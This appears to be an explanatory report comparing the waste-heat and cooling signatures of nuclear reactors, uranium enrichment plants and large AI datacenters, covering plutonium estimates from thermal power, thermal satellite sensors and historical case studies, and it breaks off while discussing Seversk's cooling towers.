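# Heat and cooling signatures of nuclear reactors and AI datacenters

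## How reactors and datacenters get rid of heat

Nuclear reactors and datacenters produce far more heat than their buildings can hold, so operators must release it into outside air or water for as long as the machines run. This leaves traces that analysts call signatures, such as vapor above a cooling tower, warmer river water below a discharge pipe, running fans, or a higher water bill. People with no access to a reactor have long used such traces to judge whether it is operating. The best-known case is North Korea's reactors at Yongbyon, a nuclear research center about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The largest AI datacenters now give off heat on the same scale as big reactors, so the same methods might reveal something about them too.

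### Where the heat comes from

In a reactor, uranium nuclei split and the fragments heat the fuel around them. A coolant (water in most power reactors, carbon dioxide gas in North Korea's older reactor) carries the heat out of the core. If the plant makes electricity, a steam turbine converts part of the heat into power and the rest is waste. Engineers therefore rate reactors in both megawatts of heat (MWt) and megawatts of electricity (MWe). According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Introduction to Reactors and Fuel Cycle* (2014), the thermal rating is typically three to five times the electrical rating. Each unit at Chernobyl, for example, made about 1,000 MWe from about 3,000 MWt, which left about 2,000 MW of waste heat for the cooling pond.

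Cooling has to continue for a while after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Without cooling, the fuel can melt (Zhang and von Hippel 2000, *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*). Operators who want to hide a running reactor still have to remove heat from the core, though they can disguise it or send it somewhere less conspicuous.

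Practically all the electricity that enters a datacenter's processors turns into heat within moments, because processors do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. Pumps, fans, refrigeration and losses in the electrical supply add to the site's power use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power, the electricity used by its computing equipment. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW, and nearly all of it ends up outdoors as heat.

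AI equipment produces this heat in an unusually small space. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organization Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a common rack in a datacenter without AI hardware. The rack is a little over 2 meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. Ordinary fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from an area that small.

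### Ways of releasing it

The simplest method is once-through cooling, in which a facility pumps in water from a river, lake or sea, uses it to absorb heat, and returns it warmer. The Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for American weapons, discharged their cooling water into the Columbia River. A cooling pond is a lake reserved for the facility, where the water slowly loses its heat to the air and is then reused. Ponds take a lot of land. Zhang and von Hippel calculate an area of about 20 square kilometers for Chernobyl's.

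Cooling towers need much less room. In a wet tower, warm water drips through packing while air flows up past it, and evaporation removes most of the heat. In natural-draft towers, the big curved ones, warm air rises unaided, as in a chimney. Mechanical-draft towers use fans and can be much lower. Most plutonium-production reactors with cooling towers use natural draft, but Israel's Dimona reactor and Pakistan's Khushab reactor use fans. A dry tower keeps the water inside pipes and only warms the air, so it must be considerably larger to remove the same amount of heat. According to Zhang and von Hippel, warming a kilogram of air from 20 °C to 30 °C absorbs 10 kilojoules, and keeping that air saturated with moisture as it warms absorbs another 28.

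In modern AI datacenters, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up heat, and transfers it to a separate water circuit that leads out of the computer halls. Both are closed loops, meaning the same liquid keeps circulating, so other equipment has to release the heat outdoors. Epoch AI describes two common arrangements, both using chillers, which are large refrigeration units. A water-cooled chiller can pass the heat to an evaporative cooling tower, or an air-cooled chiller can blow outside air over its hot coils and evaporate no water. In cool weather, some sites also use free cooling, in which outside air takes up the heat directly or through a heat exchanger while the refrigeration compressors are off.

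Once-through cooling is common at reactors but rare at datacenters. Epoch AI mentions discharging hot water into a river as a third option, but this can harm aquatic life and is regulated under the Clean Water Act in the United States. The typical AI campus has long rows of fans, rather than the warm water and tall plumes an observer would look for at a reactor.

### The same 100 MW, three ways

Suppose a facility has to release 100 MW of heat, written Q and equal to 100 million joules a second. If evaporation does all the work,

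water evaporated (kg/s) = Q ÷ L

where L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.4 million joules. The answer is about 42 kg a second, or 3,600 cubic meters a day.

If a river takes the heat instead,

water warmed (m³/s) = Q ÷ (ρ × c × ΔT)

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kg per cubic meter), c its specific heat (4,200 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the rise in temperature. For a rise of 10 °C the plant needs about 2.4 cubic meters of water every second, some 57 times as much as the tower evaporates. The plant returns that water, however, whereas the tower's water is gone.

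The formula for air is identical, with a density of about 1.2 kg per cubic meter and a specific heat of about 1,000 joules:

air warmed (m³/s) = Q ÷ (ρ × c × ΔT)

With air, the same 10 °C rise takes a flow of about 8,300 cubic meters a second, enough to fill three Olympic swimming pools every second. Air-cooled sites need so many fans to move that volume.

The evaporation figure is an upper limit. In Zhang and von Hippel's example of saturated air, evaporation removes 28 of every 38 kilojoules and warming the air removes the rest, so a wet tower in those conditions would evaporate closer to 2,700 cubic meters a day. The other two results depend on the temperature rise the operator chooses. Halving it doubles the flow and makes the discharge larger and harder to distinguish from its surroundings.

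### Why a reactor's heat is informative

Heat from a reactor is evidence about its plutonium production because both result from fission. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and neutrons. Some of the neutrons split other nuclei and keep the reaction going. Others are absorbed by uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not readily split. After two radioactive decays, the uranium becomes plutonium-239, which is used in nuclear weapons.

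One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A megawatt of heat sustained for a day (one MWt-day) is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, which takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions and uses up roughly a gram of uranium-235. A reactor that runs on natural uranium is left with slightly less than one plutonium atom for each fission, so it yields close to a gram of plutonium per MWt-day.

Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, uses 0.9 grams for reactors like North Korea's older one, which has a graphite core and gas cooling, when they make weapons-grade material:

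plutonium (kg per year) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is thermal power in MWt, and C is the capacity factor, the year's heat output as a fraction of the output at continuous full power. Albright puts the uncertainty in the conversion factor at up to 10% either way. Other analysts round the factor up to one gram, as in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Taecheon 200MWe Nuclear Reactor*, about a plant that North Korea never finished.

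At a thermal power P of 30 MWt and a capacity factor C of 80%, the formula gives 7.9 kg of plutonium a year. Zhang and von Hippel likewise estimate that a reactor needs a power of 30 MWt to make one "significant quantity" a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines that quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb after allowing for losses. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (Park and Glaser, 2024) counts 6 kg as about one weapon's worth.

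Estimates of the plutonium in a reactor's fuel depend on the total heat the fuel released over its life, so gaps in the operating history make them less certain. For the fuel North Korea unloaded from its older reactor in 1994, Albright could only place that heat between 400 and 800 MWt-days per tonne, so his plutonium estimate ranged from about 17 to 33 kg.

The rule of one gram of plutonium per MWt-day fails for other kinds of reactor, so an outsider has to know the reactor type before estimating plutonium production from heat. Park and Glaser modeled North Korea's newer light-water reactor at its nominal 100 MWt and found that it would produce 11.8 to 15.6 kg of plutonium a year, or between a third and a half of a gram per MWt-day. The yield is lower because the reactor's enriched fuel contains more uranium-235, so fewer neutrons end up in uranium-238. In their model, the plutonium stays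 weapons-grade only if the operators remove the fuel after about 200 days at full power. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, give a higher ceiling of about 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. Part of the difference may come from placing separate uranium targets in the core, which Park and Glaser left out.

A datacenter's heat measures only how much electricity it used, and the same megawatt-hour can go into training a model, answering questions or mining cryptocurrency.

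### How large these facilities are

Yongbyon's older reactor is called the "5 MWe" reactor, a label that understates its heat output. North Korea adopted the label in the early 1990s, when it was denying that the plutonium was for weapons. Outside estimates of the reactor's thermal power have ranged from 20 to 30 MWt. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the control room with a Stanford delegation in January 2004. The dials showed 25 MWt, which the site's director also gave as the design power. The generator was producing 2.2 MW of electricity, less than a tenth of the heat output. The best figure for full power is therefore 25 MWt, though the reactor has often run below it.

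AI sites have grown quickly from a base of about 100 MW. In September 2024 the largest, Colossus 1, had the computing capacity of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would have used around 70 MW, excluding the rest of the servers and the network. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in operation. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 MW on average.

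The two water columns below apply the formulas above to each facility as if all its heat left in one way.

| Facility | Heat at full power (MW) | Water evaporated (m³ per day) | Water warmed by 10 °C (m³ per second) | Source for heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon "5 MWe" reactor | 25 | 900 | 0.6 | Braun and colleagues |
| Yongbyon light-water reactor | 100 | 3,600 | 2.4 | Park and Glaser |
| Stargate Abilene datacenter | 824 (IT power only) | 29,700 | 20 | Epoch AI |
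| New Carlisle datacenter | 1,037 (IT power only) | 37,300 | 25 | Epoch AI |
| Savannah River L reactor, United States | 2,700 | 97,200 | 64 | Zhang and von Hippel |
| Largest Hanford reactors, United States | 4,400 | 158,400 | 105 | Zhang and von Hippel |

At full load, New Carlisle would give off about forty times as much heat as the reactor that has supplied most of North Korea's plutonium, and about a quarter as much as each of the largest Hanford reactors. The figures in the two datacenter rows are slightly low because they leave out power for cooling and electrical losses.

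### Three separate questions

Capacity is the most heat a site can produce and get rid of. It changes slowly, as builders add equipment, and is visible in structures and equipment such as cooling towers and chillers. Epoch AI estimates the IT power capacity of datacenters from satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

Whether a site is running depends on its load, the power it is using at a given moment. A reactor with an intact cooling tower may have been cold for years. An idle datacenter chip is switched on but has no work to do. It still draws some electricity, so a hall full of idle machines is warm, but cooler than a busy one. A finished hall waiting for its chips gives off almost no heat.

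An AI datacenter may be running training or inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and often keeps many chips working in step for weeks. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, for people typing questions or for other computing jobs. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same sites to experiment on, train and deploy models.

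Heat output alone may also not be enough to tell what a reactor is producing. In Park and Glaser's model, North Korea's light-water reactor could make only electricity, or tritium (a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of warheads), or both tritium and weapons-grade plutonium, all at 100 MWt. With zirconium-alloy cladding, the fuel would last 804 days at full power if the reactor made only electricity, 393 if it made tritium, and 198 if it made both tritium and plutonium. A single image of warm water could not distinguish the three cases, but a record of shutdowns over several years might.

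## What thermal infrared images can show, tested on uranium enrichment plants

A thermal image records heat directly, so it could show whether a facility is running. Uranium enrichment plants are a good test of this. The older type filled some of the largest roofed buildings in the world with compressors and, like an AI datacenter, turned hundreds of megawatts of electricity into heat. Analysts have published satellite measurements of plants in Ohio, China, the Netherlands and Germany, and could compare the Ohio images with the operator's records.

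### From radiation to temperature

Everything emits infrared radiation, and warmer things emit more of it. Objects cooler than 100 °C emit mostly at wavelengths longer than 8 micrometers, while visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometer. Gases in the air absorb much of the infrared spectrum but let most radiation between 8 and 14 micrometers through, so most thermal sensors work in that window. A second window lies between 3 and 5 micrometers.

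The sensor does not measure temperature. Each detector measures the infrared power arriving from one patch of ground and stores the result as a whole number. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, gives the conversion for Landsat 5, an American satellite launched in 1984:

R = 0.1238 + 0.00561 × N

T = 1,260.56 ÷ ln(60.776 ÷ R + 1)

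N is the stored number, from 0 to 255. R is the radiance, the power received per unit of area, solid angle and wavelength (in milliwatts per square centimeter per steradian per micrometer). T is the temperature in kelvin. A stored value of 142 converts to 26.6 °C and 143 to 27.0 °C, so at room temperature Landsat 5 cannot register a difference much smaller than 0.4 °C. Noise and other errors raise the practical limit to between 0.5 and 1 °C.

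The second formula treats the ground as a perfect emitter. Real surfaces emit a fraction of the ideal amount, called the emissivity, which lies between 0.85 and 1 for most non-metallic materials. An error in the emissivity causes an error in the calculated temperature. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a roof with an emissivity 1.3% higher than the ground's looks 1 °C warmer when both are at the same temperature. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity and can look cold when it is hot. Bernstein did not measure the emissivity of the roofs he studied but assumed 0.9, a typical value for concrete, rock and brick.

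The air between the roof and the satellite also affects the measurement. Humid air absorbs some of the radiation and adds some of its own, and clouds block the view entirely. According to eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*, a guide to satellite instruments, a slanting view adds further error because the sensor sees a different mix of surfaces. If uncorrected, these effects can shift the measured temperatures of a whole scene by several degrees. Analysts remove much of this error by subtracting the temperature of the surroundings from that of the building, which cancels any error that affects both equally, but not errors caused by differences in emissivity.

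Sun and wind are harder to deal with because they change the roof's actual temperature. Landsat 5 passed over Ohio at about 9:45 a.m., after the sun had begun heating the roofs. Bernstein estimates that sunlight can add 10 to 15 °C to the temperature difference between a roof and its surroundings. Even an empty building warms more than the ground, since soil carries heat downward and a thin roof over a hollow space cannot. Images taken at night or just before dawn avoid most of this heating.

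Wind brings a warm roof closer to the air temperature. Zhang and von Hippel give a roof's heat loss, in watts per square meter for each degree above the air temperature, as 11.7 + 3.8 × V, where V is the wind speed in meters per second. A wind of 6 meters per second about triples the loss compared with still air. If the heat coming up through the roof stays the same, the roof's temperature rise drops to about a third.

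### Why small hot objects disappear

Thermal images are coarser than visible ones because of diffraction, the spreading of waves as they pass through an opening. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly

detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

From 500 km up, a 1-meter mirror can separate details about 0.3 meters across in visible light, but only about 6 meters across at a wavelength of 10 micrometers. Government thermal sensors have much larger pixels, 60 to 120 meters across, because their designers wanted to cover wide areas of cropland, lakes and cities.

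A pixel that covers a hot object and its cooler surroundings records a blend of the two. When both have similar emissivities, the result is approximately

rise in the pixel = (A ÷ Ap) × (T − Tb)

where A is the area of the hot object, Ap the area of the pixel, T the object's temperature and Tb the temperature of the background.

A yard of cooling equipment 30 meters square and 15 °C warmer than the ground around it would fill 6% of a Landsat 5 pixel. That pixel would appear 0.9 °C warmer than its surroundings, right at the limit of what the satellite can detect. If the yard straddled the corner where four pixels meet, each would appear only about 0.2 °C warmer, which the satellite could not detect. In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, the same yard would fill about 70 pixels, and each would show the full 15 °C difference.

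The ground adds another difficulty. Parking lots, grass and bare soil can differ in temperature by several degrees, so a sensor may easily detect a 1 °C rise in one pixel that doesn't come from the plant.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tried the method on a reactor whose status they knew, a 60 MWt research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They obtained two Landsat 5 images of the area around it, one from a day when it was running and one from a day when it was off. According to Zhang and von Hippel, the images showed no convincing sign of the reactor's heat, which agreed with their own calculation for a small cooling tower in a 120-meter pixel.

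### The available sensors

The figures for Landsat 5, Landsat 7 and ASTER (a Japanese instrument on an American satellite) come from Zhang and von Hippel. The aircraft and drone rows assume an ordinary thermal camera with detector elements 12 micrometers wide behind a 25-millimeter lens.

| Sensor | Launched | Thermal pixel | Smallest detectable difference | Time between passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
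| Landsat 5 | 1984 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 16 days |
| Landsat 7 | 1999 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 16 days |
| ASTER | 1999 | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 16 days |
| Landsat 8 | 2013 | 100 m | 0.4 °C or better | 16 days |
| Landsat 9 | 2021 | 100 m | 0.4 °C or better | 16 days, or 8 combined with Landsat 8 |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | 2018 | about 70 m | 0.3 °C or better | irregular, often 1–5 days |
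| HotSat (SatVu) | 2023 and 2026 | 3.5 m, or up to 6.8 m at an angle | 2 °C | several passes a week, according to the company |
| Aircraft at 1.2 km | – | about 0.6 m | about 0.05 °C | as flown |
| Drone at 100 m | – | about 5 cm | about 0.05 °C | as flown |

Landsat 5 and 7 no longer operate, but their archives are still useful for studying older plants. Landsat 8 and 9 extended the free public record.

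The HotSat satellites are the biggest change for anyone studying single buildings. Their owner, the British company SatVu, sells the images to intelligence agencies, traders and plant operators, so its claims about them are also advertising. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023, and its camera failed that December. Friedland (2026), writing on monitoring solar panels from space, reports that HotSat-2 launched in April 2026 and that HotSat-3 was in development. SatVu released HotSat-2 images on May 7. According to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, the company used one to show reduced activity at India's Jamnagar refinery. A refinery is much easier to see in thermal images than a warm roof because it contains furnaces and columns at hundreds of degrees.

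HotSat gets its small pixels partly by using the shorter-wavelength window. Its detector works at 3.7 to 5 micrometers, according to SatVu's *Unlocking Hidden Insights*. By the diffraction formula, a mirror of a given size resolves details more than twice as fine at 4 micrometers as at 10. But a surface at 27 °C emits about fourteen times less at 4 micrometers than at 10, and in daytime reflected sunlight mixes with this weaker signal. This may help explain why eoPortal gives HotSat-1 a sensitivity of only 2 °C, ten times coarser than ASTER's. Each image also covers only about 4 by 4 km, according to SatVu's *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets*, so an analyst has to choose the site in advance.

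### Portsmouth, a building that turned a gigawatt into heat

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and both power reactors and bombs usually need more. A gaseous diffusion plant raises the proportion by pumping uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium-235 pass through only slightly more readily, so the gas has to go through hundreds or thousands of stages, with a compressor at each one. More than 90% of the plant's electricity becomes heat in the compressed gas, and cooling water carries this heat to towers or a river. The gas also has to stay hot, typically above 70 °C, or it could condense or freeze inside the machinery.

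The Portsmouth plant in southern Ohio had about 4,000 stages in three buildings, each covering 11 to 13 hectares. It typically drew about 1,000 MW, roughly what the computing equipment at the New Carlisle datacenter uses. That came to about 2.6 kW per square meter of building. The compressors stood on the upper floor, directly under the roof. Fresh air entered at ground level, rose past the machines and left through roof vents. Bernstein assumes the air just under the ceiling was about 60 °C, based partly on conversations with plant officials.

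He searched the Landsat archive for 1988 to 1998 and found about 200 images of the site. About 50 remained after he discarded those that were cloudy, corrupted or impossible to preview. He analyzed two of them. The first was taken on February 16, 1991, when the plant was making highly enriched uranium and the weather was cold (between −15 and −7 °C) and breezy. The second was taken on March 12, 1994, a calm day between 1 and 10 °C, when the plant was making low-enriched uranium for power reactors. For each building, he averaged the temperature over a central patch of roof and subtracted the average for the whole scene.

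| Building | Stages | Roof above surroundings, February 1991 | Roof above surroundings, March 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-333 | 640 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| X-330 | 1,100 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| X-326 | about 2,280 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three roofs stood out clearly in the 1994 image and less clearly in the 1991 one. Zhang and von Hippel, who examined the same two images, thought wind probably caused the difference. Bernstein agreed that wind and cold had weakened the 1991 signal, and estimated that a steady wind of 6.7 meters per second could cool such a roof by about 15 °C. He thought his readings could also be up to 2 °C too low because the image supplier had smoothed the data.

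To check that the machines were responsible for the warmth, he worked out how hot the roof should have been. In a steady state, the heat coming up through the roof equals the heat leaving it by contact with the air and by radiation. A simplified form of his balance is

roof rise = U × (Tin − Tair) ÷ (U + h)

Tin is the temperature under the ceiling and Tair the temperature outside. U is the heat the roof conducts per square meter for each degree of difference across it, and h is the heat its upper surface loses per square meter for each degree above the air. His values give a U of 5 and an h of about 15 in still air. With 60 °C inside and 4 °C outside, the roof should be 14 °C warmer than the air. On a 35 °C summer day the difference drops to about 6 °C, which Landsat could still detect.

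At 14 °C, the roof was losing about 200 watts per square meter, in total less than a tenth of the power the building used. The rest left through the cooling water and the vents.

When Bernstein added sunlight, he predicted a rise of about 19 °C for 1994, in line with the measurements. He calls this agreement fortuitous because he had guessed that the roof absorbed 25% of the sunlight. A dark roof might absorb 75%, and by the same calculation the sun alone would then warm it by about 12 °C, more than half the rise he measured.

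He had no image of the same buildings with everything switched off, which would have settled the question. The two images are good evidence that a running diffusion plant looks hot, but weaker evidence that a stopped one would look different, at least on a sunny morning.

The closest thing to such a test was building X-326, where the operator had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages between the two dates. Its roof was 0.6 °C cooler than X-333's in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994. The gap widened as expected, but up to 2 °C of it could come from the smoothing of the data, and small changes in emissivity could account for about another 2 °C. Bernstein therefore did not claim to have detected the shutdown. Even with most of its stages off, the building was still almost 18 °C warmer than its surroundings, and someone without the plant's records could easily have thought it was busy.

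The images did not show whether the plant was making weapons-grade uranium or reactor fuel. The roofs were cooler when it was making weapons-grade uranium, but the weather explains most of that difference.

Bernstein also found only about five clear, usable images a year, although a Landsat satellite makes about 22 daytime passes. That was probably enough for a diffusion plant, which takes two or three months to settle after starting up, but a facility that can change its output within a day could do so many times between images.

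Bernstein lists several ways an operator could have tried to mislead analysts of satellite images: adding insulation, changing the roof's emissivity, moving heat to other parts of the site, and placing unrelated heat sources in or near the building.

### Lanzhou and Jinkouhe

Long before Landsat, American intelligence agencies tried to use heat to study a diffusion plant, China's first enrichment plant, at Lanzhou on the Yellow River. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that analysts estimated from transformers and spare generating capacity that the plant could receive about 100 MW. This matched the size of its cooling towers, which did not appear to be operating in March 1963. The analysts were right about the towers, since the plant began production in January 1964.

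The CIA then tried infrared. According to *The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71* (Richelson, 2002), a collection of declassified documents, pilots from Taiwan tried several times to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared scanner over Chinese nuclear sites. The first two missions, in 1964, were aborted. A third reached Lanzhou on January 8, 1965, and led to the conclusion that the plant was operating. The aircraft flew at about 21 km, some 33 times closer to the ground than Landsat 5. At that height, an instrument with the same angular resolution as Landsat's would have had pixels less than 4 meters across.

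The conclusion was right, but it came a year after the plant had started and three months after China's first nuclear test, which used enriched uranium. Outsiders also cannot judge how strong the infrared evidence was, because censors blacked out the findings in the released CIA report, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Documents tell of US aerial spying around the world* (2002).

Landsat 5 did worse. Zhang and von Hippel report that Lanzhou's enrichment building was not detectable in an image from February 3, 1989. They estimate that at full capacity the plant drew 86 MW, or about 2.4 kW per square meter, nearly the same as Portsmouth. But the building was long and only about 60 meters wide, so it could fill at most half the width of one pixel, or a quarter of the width of each if it straddled two evenly. They left open whether the plant was off or the satellite had missed it.

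Pixel size alone does not seem to explain the missing signal. A quarter of the 11 °C that Bernstein measured on the windy morning at Portsmouth would still be almost 3 °C, several times the sensor's nominal limit. The plant may have been off, its roof may have been better insulated, or the signal may have been lost among the ordinary temperature differences of the city and the river valley. China appears to have kept the plant running to make reactor fuel from 1980 until 2000, and if it was running that day, the image was a false negative.

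A visible-light image from February 5, 2000, was easier to interpret. At a resolution of 1 meter, it showed two rows of eight cooling towers beside the enrichment building, with no vapor above them. Zhang and von Hippel took the lack of vapor as a sign that the plant was not operating. A coal-fired plant in the same image had vapor plumes, so the weather that morning allowed plumes to form.

Infrared gave clearer evidence at China's other diffusion plant, at Jinkouhe in Sichuan. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015), the analyst Catherine Dill published a Landsat 8 image showing that the plant's two long halls were warmer than their surroundings. She concluded that the plant was probably still running, although some Chinese accounts suggested that China had switched entirely to a newer technology. Local press reports supported her view, and she saw no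 construction work that would suggest a conversion. She had not yet calculated the halls' temperature and did not compare the image with one of the plant shut down, so sunlight on the two large roofs may explain some of the warmth.

In the early 1970s, American analysts expected the Jinkouhe plant to be fully operational in 1974 or 1975, while Chinese sources say it started in 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* attributes the discrepancy to a lack of good imagery.

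### Almelo, Gronau and the limits of a cool building

The newer technology is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes heavier molecules toward its wall. Centrifuges use about a tenth as much electricity as diffusion for the same amount of enrichment, and their buildings are smaller. Chilled air cools the equipment, so there is no hot space under the roof.

On July 19, 1992, Landsat 5 took thermal images of two centrifuge plants, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau just across the border in Germany. Bhupendra Jasani and his colleagues found no convincing signal from either. According to Zhang and von Hippel, Jasani's team thought both plants might have been off, but that the roofs were more likely too cool to detect. The original Almelo building was about 120 meters square, almost exactly the size of one pixel, so if it lined up with the pixel grid, its signal was diluted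 less than at Lanzhou.

Zhang and von Hippel calculate that Almelo released only 150 to 460 watts of heat per square meter, between a sixth and a seventeenth of Portsmouth's figure. An ordinary American office building uses about 70 watts per square meter. The paper also gives Almelo's total as 100 to 500 kW, which cannot be right for a building of that size. Its annual capacity of 200,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment), at 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours each, implies about 2 to 7 MW. The published total fits the much smaller Kahuta plant in Pakistan.

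By one estimate, Kahuta's centrifuges would fit into buildings of 650 to 1,100 square meters, less than a tenth of a Landsat 5 pixel. It would take 50 to 90 HotSat pixels to cover the same roof, so size would no longer be a problem. To be detected, the roof would still have to be at least 2 °C warmer than its surroundings, and the roof of a well-insulated, air-conditioned building might never get that warm.

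### What an AI datacenter's roof would look like

Current AI datacenters release at least as much heat per square meter as the Portsmouth plant in Ohio did. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, planned 1.2 GW of power for eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor, or roughly 3.2 kW per square meter. That figure includes power for cooling equipment that stands outdoors. Each building is also large enough to fill several Landsat pixels, so on heat and size alone the buildings should be as visible as Portsmouth was.

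The roof balance gives a different result. If the air under the ceiling is at 30 °C, because the operator has to keep the machines cool, and 10 cm of modern foam insulation lowers the roof's U to about 0.3, the roof would be only about 0.5 °C warmer than the outside air on a 4 °C day. On a 35 °C day it would be slightly cooler than it would be with no building heat. With a roof as conductive as the one Bernstein assumed at Portsmouth, the same hall's roof would be 6.5 °C warmer than the outside air on the cold day, so insulation accounts for most of the difference.

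Zhang and von Hippel assumed good insulation, with a U-value of 0.5, in their discussion of wind. If Portsmouth's roof had been that well insulated, the 60 °C interior would have warmed the roof by only about 2 °C, far less than Bernstein measured.

The amount of computing in a datacenter barely affects its roof temperature, because the cooling system keeps the hall at nearly the same temperature whether the chips are busy or idle. A thermal image therefore has to show the heat at the outdoor chillers and fans, which are too small for Landsat to separate from the roofs and pavement around them.

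## Vapor plumes, cooling ponds and warm rivers

Water-based cooling can leave traces that are easier to see than a warm roof. In the February 1991 thermal image of the Portsmouth enrichment plant, taken in windy conditions, the roofs were faint but vapor from the cooling towers was visible. The vapor also appeared in the visible-light image from the same pass, which has 30-meter pixels. Zhang and von Hippel cite the vapor as the sign that the plant was operating.

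### Why a cooling tower makes a cloud

Water vapor is an invisible gas. The white plume above a wet cooling tower consists of tiny water droplets, which form when air contains more vapor than it can hold. Warm air can hold much more vapor than cold air. Air that holds as much vapor as it can is saturated, and relative humidity is the vapor content as a percentage of that maximum.

Air leaves the packing of a wet tower warm and nearly saturated. It expands and cools a little as it rises, so some droplets usually form before it reaches the top. More form outside, where it mixes with colder air, for the same reason that breath fogs in winter. Zhang and von Hippel plot an example in which saturated air leaves the tower at 25 °C and the air around it is at 8 °C and 70% humidity. A cubic meter of the tower's air holds about 23 grams of vapor, and a cubic meter of the outside air about 6. An equal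 mixture is at 16.5 °C and holds 14.4 grams, slightly more than the 14.1 it can keep as gas, so it is still cloudy. With further mixing the vapor content drops below the limit and the droplets evaporate. The plume ends where

dilution = (To − Ti) ÷ (Tc − Ti)

To is the temperature of the air leaving the tower, Ti is the temperature of the outside air, and Tc is the temperature at which the mixture is exactly saturated. In this case Tc is about 14.8 °C, so the plume disappears once the tower's air has spread through about 2.5 times its original volume.

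On a desert afternoon at 30 °C and 20% humidity, a fan-driven tower might release saturated air at 27 °C. An equal mixture of that air and the outside air holds about 16 grams of vapor per cubic meter and could hold 28, so the cloud vanishes almost at the tower's rim, even though the tower is removing plenty of heat.

Turbulence matters as much as humidity. Zhang and von Hippel calculated plume lengths for a 60-meter tower at Seversk, a Russian plutonium site, with the air at 20 °C and a wind of 4 meters per second:

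| State of the air | Plume at 80% humidity | Plume at 50% humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent, as on a sunny afternoon | 50 m | 20 m |
| Neutral | 200 m | 80 m |
| Very stable, as after a clear night | 500 m | 200 m |

The tower's cooling performance is the same in all six cases, but the longest plume is 25 times the length of the shortest.

A thermal sensor detects the plume only where it contains droplets. Air and water vapor emit infrared at particular wavelengths, and the same gases higher in the atmosphere absorb most of it before it reaches a satellite. Droplets also emit in the 8 to 14 micrometer window, where the radiation gets through. Thermal images therefore show the same cloud as an ordinary camera, but they also work at night and over snow. A white plume is hard to distinguish from snow in visible light, but in the shortwave infrared, around 1.6 and 2.2 micrometers, droplets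 look bright and snow looks dark.

If the air is dry enough to confine the cloud to the mouth of the tower, thermal pixels may be too coarse to detect it. The mouth of a Seversk tower covers about 700 square meters, and the air in it would be about 14.5 °C warmer than its surroundings on a 20 °C day at 50% humidity. That would raise the temperature of a Landsat 5 pixel by 0.7 °C, which the sensor may or may not detect. An ASTER pixel would rise by about 1.3 °C, well above that sensor's detection limit of 0.2 °C.

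An operator can also remove the plume deliberately. According to Zhang and von Hippel, lowering the humidity of the outgoing air by about 10% is enough, for example by mixing in outside air before it leaves the tower. Unless the outside air is very dry, mixing it in greatly reduces the tower's cooling capacity. Some ordinary industrial towers near roads and airports avoid that loss by warming the outgoing air with a dry heat exchanger, so a missing plume is not necessarily a sign of concealment.

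### Seversk, Khushab and Dimona

The clearest early example comes from Corona, a series of American spy satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and China on film. The United States later declassified the pictures. On September 15, 1971, one of the satellites photographed Seversk, then called Tomsk-7, at a resolution of about 1.8 meters. Vapor filled the mouths of the working cooling towers, and thinner plumes drifted above them. One group of six towers very probably served a reactor of 1,200 MWt, and a group of eight served one of 1,900 MWt, or 200 to 240 MWt per tower.

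*Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000), a study of how to police a proposed ban on making material for nuclear weapons, gives those power figures as the reactors' average output over three decades, along with estimates of about 10 and 14 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The figures did not come from the photograph, which shows that both reactors were hot on one September morning.

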